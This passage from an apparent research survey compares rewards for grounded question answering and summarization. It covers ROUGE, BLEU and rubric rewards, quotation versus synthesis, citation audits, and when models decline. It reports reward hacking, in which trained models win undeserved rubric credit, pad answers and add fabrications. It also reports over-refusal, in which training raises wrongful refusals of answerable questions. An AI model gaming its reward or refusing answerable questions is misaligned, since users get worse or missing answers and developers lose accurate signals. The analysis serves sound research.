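Others soon reported similar problems. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) found that a ROUGE-L reward raised ROUGE but lowered scores on measures based on question answering. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) used a reward learned from 2,500 human ratings of 500 summaries instead of one based on reference summaries. People rated the resulting summaries above those of the leading systems, which were trained on 287,000 reference summaries.

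*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) strengthened the case for such learned rewards by comparing ways to predict which of two summaries of a Reddit post people would prefer. ROUGE agreed with a human rater 56.9 percent of the time, exactly as often as a rule that picks the longer summary. Raters agreed with one another 70.8 percent of the time, and a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters agreed with them 69.7 percent of the time. BLEU did much better on the Chatbot Arena pairs, where it beat the length rule by nine points. Those pairs came from different chatbots, some much stronger than others, so the better answer was probably easier to identify. The task is harder in reinforcement learning, which compares several answers from a single model.

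Long answers give a model more ways to exploit the score. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) built a system that topped a public ranking based partly on ROUGE-L. The ranking used ELI5, a set of questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. They found that repeating the question several times, or giving a randomly chosen answer to another question, could score higher than established systems. Their own system outscored answers written by people, although human judges preferred the human answers by 68 to 14 percent in one comparison and 72 to 17 percent in another.

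Krishna and colleagues also tested whether the system was using the Wikipedia passages in its prompt. When they replaced those passages with random ones, the ROUGE-L score barely changed, from 24.4 to 24.2, and human judges had no clear preference between the two sets of answers. An answer can therefore get a high overlap score without using the source text it is supposed to be based on. A developer who wants answers based on retrieved passages would need some other check.

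Chang and colleagues attribute their better results to stronger starting models, better reference answers and better training algorithms. BLEU's formula may also help because it penalizes both padding and brevity, whereas Krishna and colleagues found that longer outputs tended to score higher on ROUGE-L.

Even so, a model can now write better than its references. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) found that people overwhelmingly preferred news summaries from GPT-3, which was given only a description of the task, to those from models fine-tuned on large sets of reference summaries. Neither comparison with the reference summaries nor automatic measures that use no reference could reliably measure the quality of GPT-3's summaries. Rewarding GPT-3 for resembling those references might well have made its summaries worse.

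An overlap reward also gives no credit for correct content that the reference answer omits. In the bridge example, the reference answer was "Eleven workers died while building San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge". "Construction took four years" is true and faithful to the passage, but it scores zero because it shares no words with the reference answer. Adding this sentence to a good summary would lower the summary's BLEU score. Using more reference answers makes such omissions less likely, but it brought little benefit in training. Chang and colleagues got a lower average with five reference answers per prompt than with their original mixture of single ones (44.2 against 45.3), and Jiang and colleagues gained only 0.4 points by using three instead of one.

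### Rubrics drawn from reference answers

A rubric is meant to reward the content of a reference answer regardless of its wording. It is a list of weighted criteria, such as "tells the user to seek emergency care". A judge model checks which criteria an output meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight. RubricHub, a large collection of rubrics that several 2026 studies use for training, derives its criteria from reference answers. A model can meet the criteria in its own words, so this kind of reward doesn't favor copying.

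Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with these rubrics. They used either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a much better one, GPT-OSS-120B, and had a panel of three leading models check the results. With the weak judge, the model increasingly earned credit it didn't deserve. The share of criteria newly credited by the judge but rejected by the whole panel rose from 39 percent early in the medical training to 65 percent by the end. With the better judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

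The larger problem remained even with the better judge. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the starting model on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. As training went on, answers became longer and contained more incorrect claims. In this case, a reward derived from reference answers seems to have increased fabrication without any copying.

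The likely reason is that a rubric mostly lists things an answer should contain. Mahmoud and colleagues classified almost 13,000 criteria and found that those rewarding the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2 percent of the weight. Criteria that required the judge to verify a claim or that prohibited something carried only 8.6 percent. A rubric writer can easily list the facts in a good answer but can't list every false statement a model might add. The researchers note that their evidence for this explanation is correlational. They also trained only one model per setting, and the panel consists of language models rather than doctors.

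*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found an even larger gap and ran experiments to test its causes. After training on medical rubrics, Qwen3-4B's rubric score, which the paper calls "coverage" although it doesn't measure copied words, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score for appropriateness, based on criteria that doctors wrote and that weren't used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' criteria for that case. One of them was that the answer should not bury the advice to see a doctor. In another case, the instruction to call 911 came after more than 2,000 characters.

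The paper traces this to how the reward adds up the criteria. A reminder to drink enough water can add as much to the reward as a correct decision about whether the patient needs an ambulance, and it is far easier to produce. The researchers showed this without any training by editing the starting model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming one more specific item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

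Cutting the trained model's answers by 42 percent did not make them more appropriate, so length alone was not the cause. Grouping the same criteria, so that the model got credit for a group only if it met all of them, recovered about a third of the loss. The researchers' full method also cancels the credit for a group if the answer makes a specified serious mistake, such as delaying urgent care. This method raised appropriateness to 36.8, still far below the starting model. In tests of writing and dialogue, however, two judges who saw no rubric preferred the trained models overall.

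The harm also takes time to appear. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) followed an eight-billion-parameter model through 600 steps of training on medical rubrics. Two judges, the one used in training and a stronger one, scored the model on a separate medical test. Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 percent. Developers who check regularly with an independent judge could therefore stop training in time to keep the real improvement. Leaving out a random third to half of the criteria at each step slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Other groups have tried rewriting the rubrics as the model changes.

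A model may learn more from a complete reference answer than from a list of criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also reports on a version of Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on full answers from RubricHub, with no reward. It scored higher than the starting model on appropriateness, and it scored 35.1 percent on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, against 31.9 percent for the model trained on summed criteria. But its score on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, fell by almost six points, a larger drop than for any model trained with a rubric reward.

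## What copying costs the reader in synthesis and usefulness

Advocates and critics of copying disagree first about how it affects the reader. Several teams have asked people to rate copied and reworded answers, and which kind rated higher depended on the type of question.

### What synthesis consists of

A writer turning several passages into one answer can *reword* a statement, *condense* a passage by dropping what the reader doesn't need, *combine* statements from different places, or *infer* something that no passage states. Copying rules out rewording by definition and nearly always rules out inference, but it leaves some room for condensing and combining.

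A system that copies can condense by choosing which sentences to keep and by trimming them. In 2000, Jing and McKeown described a "cut and paste" summarizer based on an analysis of human-written abstracts. The summarizer removed inessential phrases from extracted sentences and merged the remaining phrases into new sentences. Its summaries would still have high coverage.

Combining passages is harder. If two quotations placed side by side overlap, the reader has to work out what the second one adds. *Revisiting Sentence Union Generation as a Testbed for Text Consolidation* (2023) tests this skill on its own by asking models to merge partly overlapping sentences without having to decide what to include.

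When sources conflict, a good summary should reflect the balance between them. A film review rarely states what critics thought on average, so quoting reviews usually can't supply that information. But a model that writes in its own words may get the balance wrong too. DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, found that models up to GPT-4 reacted too much to the order of the reviews and too little to changes in the ratio of positive to negative ones.

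Inference is the clearest case. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, give the example of a user who asks whether the directors of two films, *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division*, come from the same country. An answer made of quotations gave four facts in just over 50 words:

- Enrique Dawi directed the first film.
- Dawi was an Argentine director.
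- Reg Traviss directed the second film.
- Traviss is a British director.

The reader still has to match each nationality to a film, compare the two and conclude that the answer is no. A version that was free to draw conclusions began with "No" and gave each director's nationality, all in 22 words.

Nineteen of those 22 words also occur in the quotations, a coverage of 0.86, but the word that answers the question does not. An answer can therefore borrow most of its words and still save the reader the work of synthesis. Pham and colleagues' five-word rule handles this example better, since it would count only the title of the first film as copied.

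### From extracts to free writing

Worledge and colleagues compared five kinds of answer that allow progressively more of these operations:

- *Extracts* are a list of passages of about 1,000 characters each, much like a page of search results.
- A *quoted* answer joins exact quotations with as few other words as possible.
- A *paraphrased* answer puts the same information in different words, without adding or removing any.
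- An *entailed* answer may also condense, combine and infer, provided that every sentence follows from the quotations it cites.
- A *free* answer, which they call "abstractive", may add claims that no cited source supports.

GPT-4 wrote the quoted answer from the passages and then rewrote it as each of the last three kinds, so all the answers to a question drew on the same passages. Differences in their ratings therefore come mostly from the writing, not the search. The researchers tested two other systems. In one, GPT-4 answered without passages and a Google tool then looked for supporting sources. The other was Google's chatbot Gemini, as it was in August and September 2024.

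Crowdworkers rated how useful each of the seven systems' answers to 480 questions seemed, on a scale from one to three. The researchers also timed them as they checked individual sentences against the cited passages.

Worledge and colleagues found that perceived utility rose by as much as 200 percent as answers became freer. The percentage is hard to interpret because even a move from the bottom of a three-point scale to the top is only a 200 percent rise, so they presumably rescaled the ratings first. The order of the systems is more informative. Quoted answers were rated significantly more useful than extracts, paraphrased answers slightly more useful than quoted ones, and entailed answers clearly more useful than paraphrased ones.

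The share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as 50 percent over the same range. The table shows the average length of each kind of answer and the share of its sentences that the cited sources fully supported, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Kind of answer | Words | Sentences fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts | 236 | all, by definition |
| Quoted | 57 | 90% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 89% |
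| Entailed | 33 | 85% |
| Free | 38 | 76% |
| GPT-4, sources found afterwards | 34 | 43% |
| Gemini | 48 | 17% |

(The paper's text gives the figure for Gemini as 15 percent.) The steep losses are at the bottom of the table, where systems added their own claims or attached citations after writing. Entailed answers, which do everything synthesis requires, are only five points below quoted ones.

That difference understates the risk. About two thirds of the failures in quoted answers were sentences with no citation, which a reader notices immediately. In entailed answers, four fifths of the failures were sentences whose citations supported them only partly or not at all. Among cited sentences, about 3 percent of the quoted ones and 12 percent of the entailed ones lacked full support. RAGTruth's annotators found a similar gap between copied and authored sentences. The two measures differ, since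 a true sentence fails the citation test if it cites the wrong passage. But synthesis by a model like GPT-4 evidently carried some risk of error.

Newer models may have less trouble with synthesis. Phanse, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *MSRS* that models struggled to combine several sources even when given exactly the right documents, but that reasoning models did significantly better than others.

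Checking also took longer as answers moved away from their sources. A paraphrased sentence took over 40 percent longer to check than a quoted one with the same information, and a sentence from GPT-4 with sources found afterwards took up to three times as long. The instructions had assured raters that every quotation was exact, so they only had to check that it wasn't out of context, a benefit readers don't get from unmarked copying.

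The checking time that quoting saves per sentence may not add up to much over a whole answer, because quoted answers have nearly twice as many sentences as entailed ones. Among answers with a citation in every sentence, Worledge and colleagues found that a whole entailed answer took about as long to check as a quoted one, or somewhat longer.

### Which questions need more than quotation

The questions came from four sources: ordinary Google searches, similar searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that require several steps of reasoning, and requests for medical advice. Entailed answers seemed more useful than quoted ones for all four. To find out why, the researchers examined quoted answers rated below the top score, each of which could have more than one fault.

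| Type of question | Quoted answers below the top rating | Most common faults among them |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 31% | too long (38%), no relevant source found (28%) |
| Simplified language | 28% | unsuitable style (72%), too long (44%) |
| Multi-step reasoning | 26% | too long (63%), no conclusion (53%) |
| Medical advice | 19% | too long (80%) |

The first column supports the case for copying, since at least two thirds of the quoted answers to every type of question got the top rating. Much of the trouble with web searches arose because the search found nothing relevant or GPT-4 missed the answer in the passages, which had little to do with quotation.

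Rewording helped mainly when readers needed simpler language. One quoted answer used the words "bicameral" and "synodical" to explain the Episcopal Church to a third-grader, and a paraphrase replaced them with simpler ones. For multi-step and medical questions, readers did not find paraphrased answers more useful. They wanted a conclusion or a shorter text, so copied answers were less useful because they didn't draw inferences or condense the source, not because they kept its wording.

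However, condensing can remove important information. When asked how often a person with diabetes should check their blood sugar, GPT-4 produced nine quotations. One described a separate blood test that patients get at least twice a year "or as often as he recommends", where "he" is the doctor. The entailed answer was much shorter and easier to follow, but it kept only "at least twice a year" and left out the doctor's recommendation, which may be what matters for some patients.

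Worledge and colleagues base their recommendations on what a question requires and how much harm an error could do:

- Questions that call for simpler language or a concise conclusion should get entailed or free answers.
- Medical advice should stay closer to quotation than, for example, ideas for a birthday party.
- Ordinary web searches get no recommendation of their own, so the choice depends on the stakes.
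- Professionals who need to find and read documents, such as lawyers, are best served by extracts or quotations.
- If the stakes are high and the text also needs rewriting, as when a patient wants their medical records in plain language, they suggest a paraphrased or entailed answer that an expert checks.

The advice on medical questions contradicts the ratings, since raters found entailed answers more useful there too. The researchers give weight to a risk that the utility scores don't measure. Their survey of 200 people offers some support, because respondents who had used both search engines and chatbots tended to prefer search engines for high-stakes questions.

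How much copying hurts readers depends on how often people ask each type of question. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 24,000 conversations with chatbots that search the web, and used GPT-4.1 to sort the prompts by purpose. Only 19.3 percent were requests to look up a fact. Most of the others were requests for things like analysis, recommendations, explanations or synthesis, which a quotation alone is less likely to provide. The conversations came from a public testing site whose visitors may not be typical users, but a model that could only quote would probably disappoint many of them.

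### Copying in deployed search engines

An earlier study suggests that copying already made some commercial products less useful. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) put 1,450 questions to four systems that answer with citations. Human raters scored how helpful and informative each answer seemed on a five-point scale and checked whether the cited pages supported it. On average, 74.5 percent of citations supported their sentences (citation precision), and citations fully supported only 51.5 percent of sentences. In the table, BLEU measures how closely the sentences match the passages that support them.

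| System | Citation precision | Perceived utility | BLEU with cited pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5 | 4.34 | 44.1 |
| Perplexity | 72.7 | 4.56 | 22.3 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0 | 4.48 | 30.0 |
| YouChat | 63.6 | 4.62 | 28.6 |

The systems with more precise citations seemed less useful, with a correlation of −0.96. Precision also rose with their answers' similarity to the cited pages, with a correlation of 0.80. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that copying explains both results, because copied sentences are nearly always supported but may not address the question.

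The correlations are weak evidence because they rest on four data points and Bing Chat strongly influences both. Among the other three systems, the correlation between BLEU and precision is negative, at about −0.4. The systems also differed in many ways besides how closely they copied, and the most and least useful were only 0.28 points apart.

One of the examples also suggests a different explanation. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution. The citations were accurate, but the passages were about the wrong subject, so rewording them would not have improved the answer. Few web pages answer such a question directly, so a useful reply would have needed more relevant sources and some reasoning of its own.

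In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested commercial systems in August 2025. Citation accuracy ranged from 31 percent for GPT-5's ordinary web search to 79 percent for its "deep research" mode, which searches at length and writes a report. That mode also had the highest share of statements relevant to the question, at 87.5 percent, so accurate citation need not reduce relevance. However, its reports averaged 142 statements, more than most people would be willing to check.

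Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, examined 761,495 citations from ten models and judged that 30.6 percent misrepresented their source. The rate ranged from 12.3 percent for a small Claude model to 44.9 percent for the worst model. Models that reported their sources accurately tended to choose less suitable ones, such as blogs, and a model that copies would have the same weakness.

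Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, found that the cited page supported the claim in only 39 to 77 percent of cases, even for the strongest models. Accuracy dropped sharply as the models searched more. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) reports lower error rates, but counts answers instead of citations. It found unfaithful citations in 6.4 percent of answers when a model relied on previews in search results, and in 2.3 percent when it cited a page it had opened. The audits define and count errors differently, so the lower rates don't show that systems have improved. They do suggest that a model might become more accurate by reading its sources more thoroughly, without copying more from them.

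Neither Venkit and colleagues nor Seo and colleagues measured copying or asked users how useful the answers were. The evidence for the relationship Liu and colleagues proposed therefore still comes mainly from four early-2023 products.

### How far ratings measure usefulness

Part of the penalty for copying comes from the rating scale. Worledge and colleagues reserved the top score for answers that were concise and seemed satisfying, and the lowest for answers with too many irrelevant details. Lists of extracts averaging 236 words were unlikely to score well. They also hid the citations while people rated usefulness, so answers got no credit for being easy to check.

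Raters can also like an answer that is wrong. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that their raters may not have known enough to judge correctness. The entailed answer about the Episcopal Church told the third-grader that its members work together "to make sure everyone agrees", but the quotation it cited mentioned only an emphasis on shared authority, which is not the same as unanimity. A reader who finds the sentence clear and friendly has no reason to suspect the error.

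Pham and colleagues found that the share of expected answers fell after training. This is a more objective sign of lost usefulness, but their model's answers had also become much shorter.

Citations can mislead raters too. In Search Arena, users tended to vote for answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations were associated with votes almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). Users also preferred longer answers, which is hard to reconcile with the preference for brevity in the study by Worledge and colleagues. Expertise may change these preferences. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 12,249 comparisons by researchers who had access to the cited papers. The researchers favored answers that cited a wider range of sources but had fewer citations overall.

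Making answers easier to check helps if readers can't reliably recognize wrong ones, but checking faster doesn't always make readers more accurate. *HoT* (2025) tested answers in which the model highlighted the facts it had taken from the question. The highlights cut checking time from 62 to 47 seconds, but users correctly judged only about 55 percent of the wrong answers.

The form of the supporting material makes a large difference. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to judge AI-generated answers about science articles, and 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw three extracts from it, and the third read a language model's explanation. The last column is calculated from average accuracy and acceptance.

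| Supporting material | Seconds per answer | Judgements correct | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | about 26% |
| Three extracts | 33.0 | 83.1% | about 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | about 60% |

People given extracts worked faster than those given the full article, and their overall accuracy was not significantly different. People given the model's explanation worked faster still, but it led them to accept most of the wrong answers. The researchers had asked the model to justify each answer whether or not it was right, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm.

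These results favor having the model answer in its own words and show exact extracts beside the answer, as GopherCite did in 2022. The reader doesn't have to assemble the conclusion and can still check it against the source. This works less well for answers that draw on a whole document. When people judged lists and summaries, those with three extracts did slightly worse than those with the full article. The difference was not statistically significant, but a few short passages may well leave out something a summary depends on.

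## What the model does when the reference does not cover the question

An extract shown beside an answer helps only if the source contains relevant text. A search can easily return passages that are on topic but don't answer the question, and the model must then do something other than extract from them.

Suppose the source text is the two-sentence passage about the Golden Gate Bridge, and a user asks who the bridge's chief engineer was. The answer isn't in the passage. The model can decline, copy a nearby sentence, answer from memory (with or without saying so) or make up a name.

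### What a faithfulness reward pays for each response

The reward is the share of sentences that the checker finds supported, so the reward for declining to answer depends on whether the checker counts a sentence like "The passage does not contain the answer" as supported. A developer can instead leave such sentences out of the count and give a fixed reward to a response that only refuses.

| Response | Example | Checker accepts refusals | Checker rejects refusals | Refusals left out |
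|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | "The passage does not contain the answer." | 1 | 0 | developer's choice |
| Copy a nearby sentence | "The Golden Gate Bridge opened to traffic in May 1937." | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer from memory and say so | "The passage does not contain the answer. The chief engineer was Joseph Strauss." | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer from memory without saying so | "The chief engineer was Joseph Strauss." | 0 | 0 | 0 |
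| Invent | "The chief engineer was John Roebling." | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pham and colleagues' ordinary faithfulness reward had no special rule for refusals, which their checker usually accepted. When the checker accepts a refusal, declining to answer earns full marks, and so does quoting an irrelevant sentence. Giving the right name with a warning about its origin is probably the most helpful response, but it earns only half marks, and deleting the name would double its reward. If the checker rejects refusals, only the irrelevant quotation earns anything. Under every rule, the right name earns no more than the wrong one, because the reward measures only agreement with the passage.

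Another drawback of accepting refusals is that the checker can't verify them, because it receives the passages and the sentence being checked but not the question. "The passage does not contain the answer" can therefore earn full marks even when the answer is there, so a model can avoid the risk of an error by declining to answer.

Giving no credit for refusals leads to the opposite error. The reward that Pham and colleagues propose credits only informative sentences in the model's own words. Models trained with it answered most of the questions that the starting models had rightly declined. A judge model tended to prefer the refusals, and the new answers won only 32.3 percent of 181 comparisons, counting a tie as half a win.

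### Right and wrong refusals

After training with the faithfulness reward and a KL penalty, Qwen3.5-4B declined 43.9 percent of questions, but that rate doesn't show whether it declined the right ones. The prompt had told the models to say so if the passages lacked the answer, and the passages often did. In ELI5, for example, the judge found the answer in the passages for only 70 of the 300 questions given to this model. Qwen3.5-4B declined 76 percent of the ELI5 questions, close to the 77 percent for which the judge found no answer, but the questions it declined may have included some of the 70 that the passages did answer.

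Pham and colleagues therefore had the judge check whether the passages answered the questions that the models refused. Before training, the passages didn't answer 85.4 percent of the four models' 575 refused questions. After training with the KL penalty, the share was 79.0 percent, but the refusal rates for each dataset imply that total refusals had risen to about 2,000. Wrongful refusals, where the passages did answer the question, thus rose from about 84 to about 420, and correct ones rose from about 490 to about 1,580.

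So roughly three quarters of the additional refusals followed the prompt's instructions. Pham and colleagues count the rise as a shortcut, which seems too harsh. But the fivefold increase in wrongful refusals is a real drawback. They rose from at most 2 percent to at most 9 percent of the questions that the passages answered.

These figures also depend on who judges whether a passage answers the question. Pham and colleagues used only ClapNQ questions that the dataset's creators had labeled answerable. Qwen3.5-4B declined 3.0 percent of them before training and 22.7 percent afterwards, and by those labels every refusal was wrong. But the judge found the answer in the passage for only 235 of the 300 questions, so some of the 68 refusals after training were probably defensible.

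Nearly all the increase came from the two Qwen models. After training with the same reward, the two Llama models declined slightly fewer questions. These results are from 2026, but models this small are weak evidence of how often the leading chatbots wrongly decline to answer.

### True statements that the source lacks

A model that keeps strictly to its source also leaves out things that are true. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, counted how often a summarizer's additions are correct. They checked 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 BART summaries of XSum articles, and looked up any that the article didn't support.

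BART had added 862 of these details from outside the articles. Of those, 441 (51 percent) were true, and the rest were false or impossible to confirm. For example, one article about asylum seekers mentioned only "Mr Juncker", and the summary called him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. Maynez and colleagues found unfaithful summaries to be false far more often, but they studied other models and judged whole summaries, where one false detail can make the whole summary false.

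If a faithfulness reward removed all such additions, it would remove about one true detail for every false or doubtful one. Some readers would miss the true details more than others. Someone who follows European politics doesn't need Juncker's title, but others may not understand the summary without it.

Cao and colleagues tried a reward that penalizes only false additions, using a classifier that compares how probable a detail is with and without the article. If both probabilities are low, the detail is probably invented. After training, the share of details classified as true rose from 82.8 to 90.1 percent, and the share classified as true but unsupported by the article rose from 21.4 to 24.0 percent. The summaries had as many two-word sequences not found in the article as before, so the model hadn't become more accurate by copying.

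The same classifier supplied the reward and both of those scores, which probably makes the result look better than it is. Only 61 percent of the details the classifier labels unsupported but true are actually both. Two separate measures of faithfulness also improved, though one only slightly.

Additions from memory also call for caution because much of BART's background knowledge seems to have come from XSum's own training articles. A model asked about people or events outside its training data would have less to draw on, and a reader could not tell from the wording that it was guessing.

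### Passages that almost answer the question

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied what models do when the passages they are given don't cover the question. They call a passage *sufficient* if it contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the passage sufficient. The answer need not be true, so a false passage can be sufficient.

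They labeled 115 difficult pairs of questions and passages by hand. In 52 of them the passages were insufficient. The table shows how many of those 52 questions three leading models of 2024 declined, got wrong and got right:

| Model | Declined | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26 | 21 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 32 | 8 | 12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28 | 19 | 5 |

All three models declined to answer at least half the time, but Gemini and Claude gave a wrong answer to more than a third of the questions. Giving models passages to read seems to make them overconfident. On a set of questions whose answers change over time, Gemini declined every question without passages but only 18.6 percent with them.

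When the passages were sufficient, Claude wrongly declined to answer 11.1 percent of the questions and answered 3.2 percent incorrectly. Gemini declined only 1.6 percent but got 14.3 percent wrong. Which model a developer would prefer depends on whether they count only wrongful refusals or only errors.

A rule to decline whenever the passages are insufficient would also discard many correct answers. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that often require combining facts, four models answered between 38 and 60 percent of questions correctly when the passages were insufficient. Some of these answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, and in many other cases the model already knew the answer. In others, the passages supplied a missing fact and the model remembered the rest. For example, one question asked which role an actress from a certain film played in a television series. The passages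 listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the model had to remember those. A faithfulness reward would probably not reward such an answer, since the passages don't support it.

Joren and colleagues propose using a separate small model to decide when the main model should answer, based on how confident the main model is and whether the passages are sufficient. With this method, the share of correct answers among those given rose by 2 to 10 percent. The developer can adjust the threshold for answering without retraining the main model.

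### Teaching a model when to decline

Training can also teach the main model itself to decline. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) introduced Trust-Align, which uses DPO on 19,000 pairs of answers. If the documents don't answer the question, the preferred response is a refusal and the rejected one is an attempt at an answer. If they do, the preferred response is a correct answer with citations, and the rejected one has some fault, such as an unnecessary refusal.

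Prompting alone had given erratic results. On ASQA, the documents contained at least a partial answer to 64 percent of the questions, but Llama-3-8B answered only 1.5 percent of all the questions, while the much smaller Qwen-2.5-1.5B answered 98.5 percent.

The researchers score refusals by averaging two F1 scores, one for declining and one for answering. The F1 score for declining combines precision (the share of refusals that were right) with recall (the share of unanswerable questions the model declined). On ASQA, a model that answers everything scores 39 out of 100, and one that declines everything scores 26. Two Llama models trained on data without refusals answered every question and scored 39. When the training data included refusals, both scored about 66.

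However, the average does not show a substantial drawback. The published scores and answer rates are enough to calculate how many questions of each kind a model declined. FRONT, in the table, is an earlier training method meant to improve citations.

| Model | Questions | Unanswerable ones declined | Answerable ones declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B with FRONT | ASQA | 11% | 1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B with Trust-Align | ASQA | 42% | 11% |
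| Llama-3-8B with FRONT | ASQA | 2% | under 1% |
| Llama-3-8B with Trust-Align | ASQA | 65% | 32% |
| Llama-3-8B with Trust-Align | ExpertQA | 93% | 62% |
| GPT-4o, prompting only | ExpertQA | 49% | 2% |

After training, Llama-3-8B declined most of the questions it should have, but also a third of those it could have answered. On ExpertQA, which was not part of the training data, it declined more than half of the answerable questions. Some of those refusals are understandable, because Song and colleagues count a question as answerable if the documents support even one of the expected claims. GPT-4o distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions better without this training. A more capable model may therefore need less training to decline, though GPT-4o still answered half of the unanswerable questions.

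Song and colleagues count any answer from memory as an error if the documents don't contain it, even if it is true. They acknowledge that in many applications the model is supposed to use its own knowledge and the documents only help. In those applications, some of the refusals in the table's third column would also be mistakes.

### Reference answers the model could not have known

A reward based on a reference answer can give credit for a true statement that no passage supports, but it also risks teaching the model to guess. Suppose the reference answer is "The chief engineer was Joseph Strauss" and the model doesn't know the name. "I don't know" scores zero on ROUGE-1 because it shares no words with the reference answer, while the wrong answer "The chief engineer was John Roebling" scores 0.67 because it shares four words out of six.

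Exact grading gives no credit for a wrong name, but the model still has an incentive to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one. A student who doesn't know the answer should always guess. By the same logic, a model that never expresses uncertainty will outscore an otherwise identical one that does. Most benchmarks are graded this way, so developers who optimize for them may unintentionally encourage hallucination.

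The incentive depends on the scores for each outcome. If a right answer scores 1, a refusal scores r and a wrong answer costs w, then a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)w. Guessing pays if this is more than r, that is, if

p > (r + w) ÷ (1 + w)

An ordinary exam gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or a blank, so even a tiny chance of being right justifies a guess. If a wrong answer instead loses one point, the model should answer only when it is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong answer loses three points, the model should answer only when it is at least 75 percent sure.

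A model will never know every fact. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong right after pretraining. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

An older concern is that teaching a model new facts may itself encourage fabrication. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary, Gekhman and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning on new information could lower the hallucination rate at first and raise it later.

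Joren and colleagues provide more direct evidence that reference answers can discourage refusals. Given passages, Mistral-7B declined to answer 11.8 percent of the questions in MuSiQue, which require several steps of reasoning. After fine-tuning on 2,000 reference answers, it declined none. Its correct answers rose from 28.8 to 31.4 percent, but its wrong answers rose from 59.4 to 68.6 percent. The researchers then replaced a fifth of the reference answers with "I don't know" for questions whose passages were insufficient. The model still declined only 2.2 percent of the time and was wrong even more often.

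This was imitation, not reinforcement learning, so it doesn't prove that an overlap reward has the same effect. Chang and colleagues compared the two kinds of training but didn't measure refusals.

### Rewarding an admission of ignorance

Reinforcement learning can reduce the incentive to guess by rewarding the model for declining to answer. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave the model 1 point for a short answer that matched the reference answer, 0.1 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. With these scores, guessing earns more on average than declining only if the chance of being right is above 10 percent.

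GRPO can amplify the small reward of 0.1 for refusing. If a group of eight answers contains two refusals and six wrong answers, the average reward is 0.025, and the refusals get an advantage of +1.7. If one of the wrong answers had been right, the average would be 0.15, and the refusals would get a slightly negative advantage. Training therefore encourages refusals mainly on questions the model almost never gets right, where refusing is appropriate.

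The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on two sets of factual questions, with no passages provided. The last column covers responses that were neither right nor wrong.

| Questions | Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Before | 33.7% | 65.9% | 0.4% |
| TriviaQA | After | 45.4% | 28.9% | 25.7% |
| SimpleQA | Before | 2.7% | 70.6% | 26.7% |
| SimpleQA | After | 1.8% | 13.0% | 85.2% |

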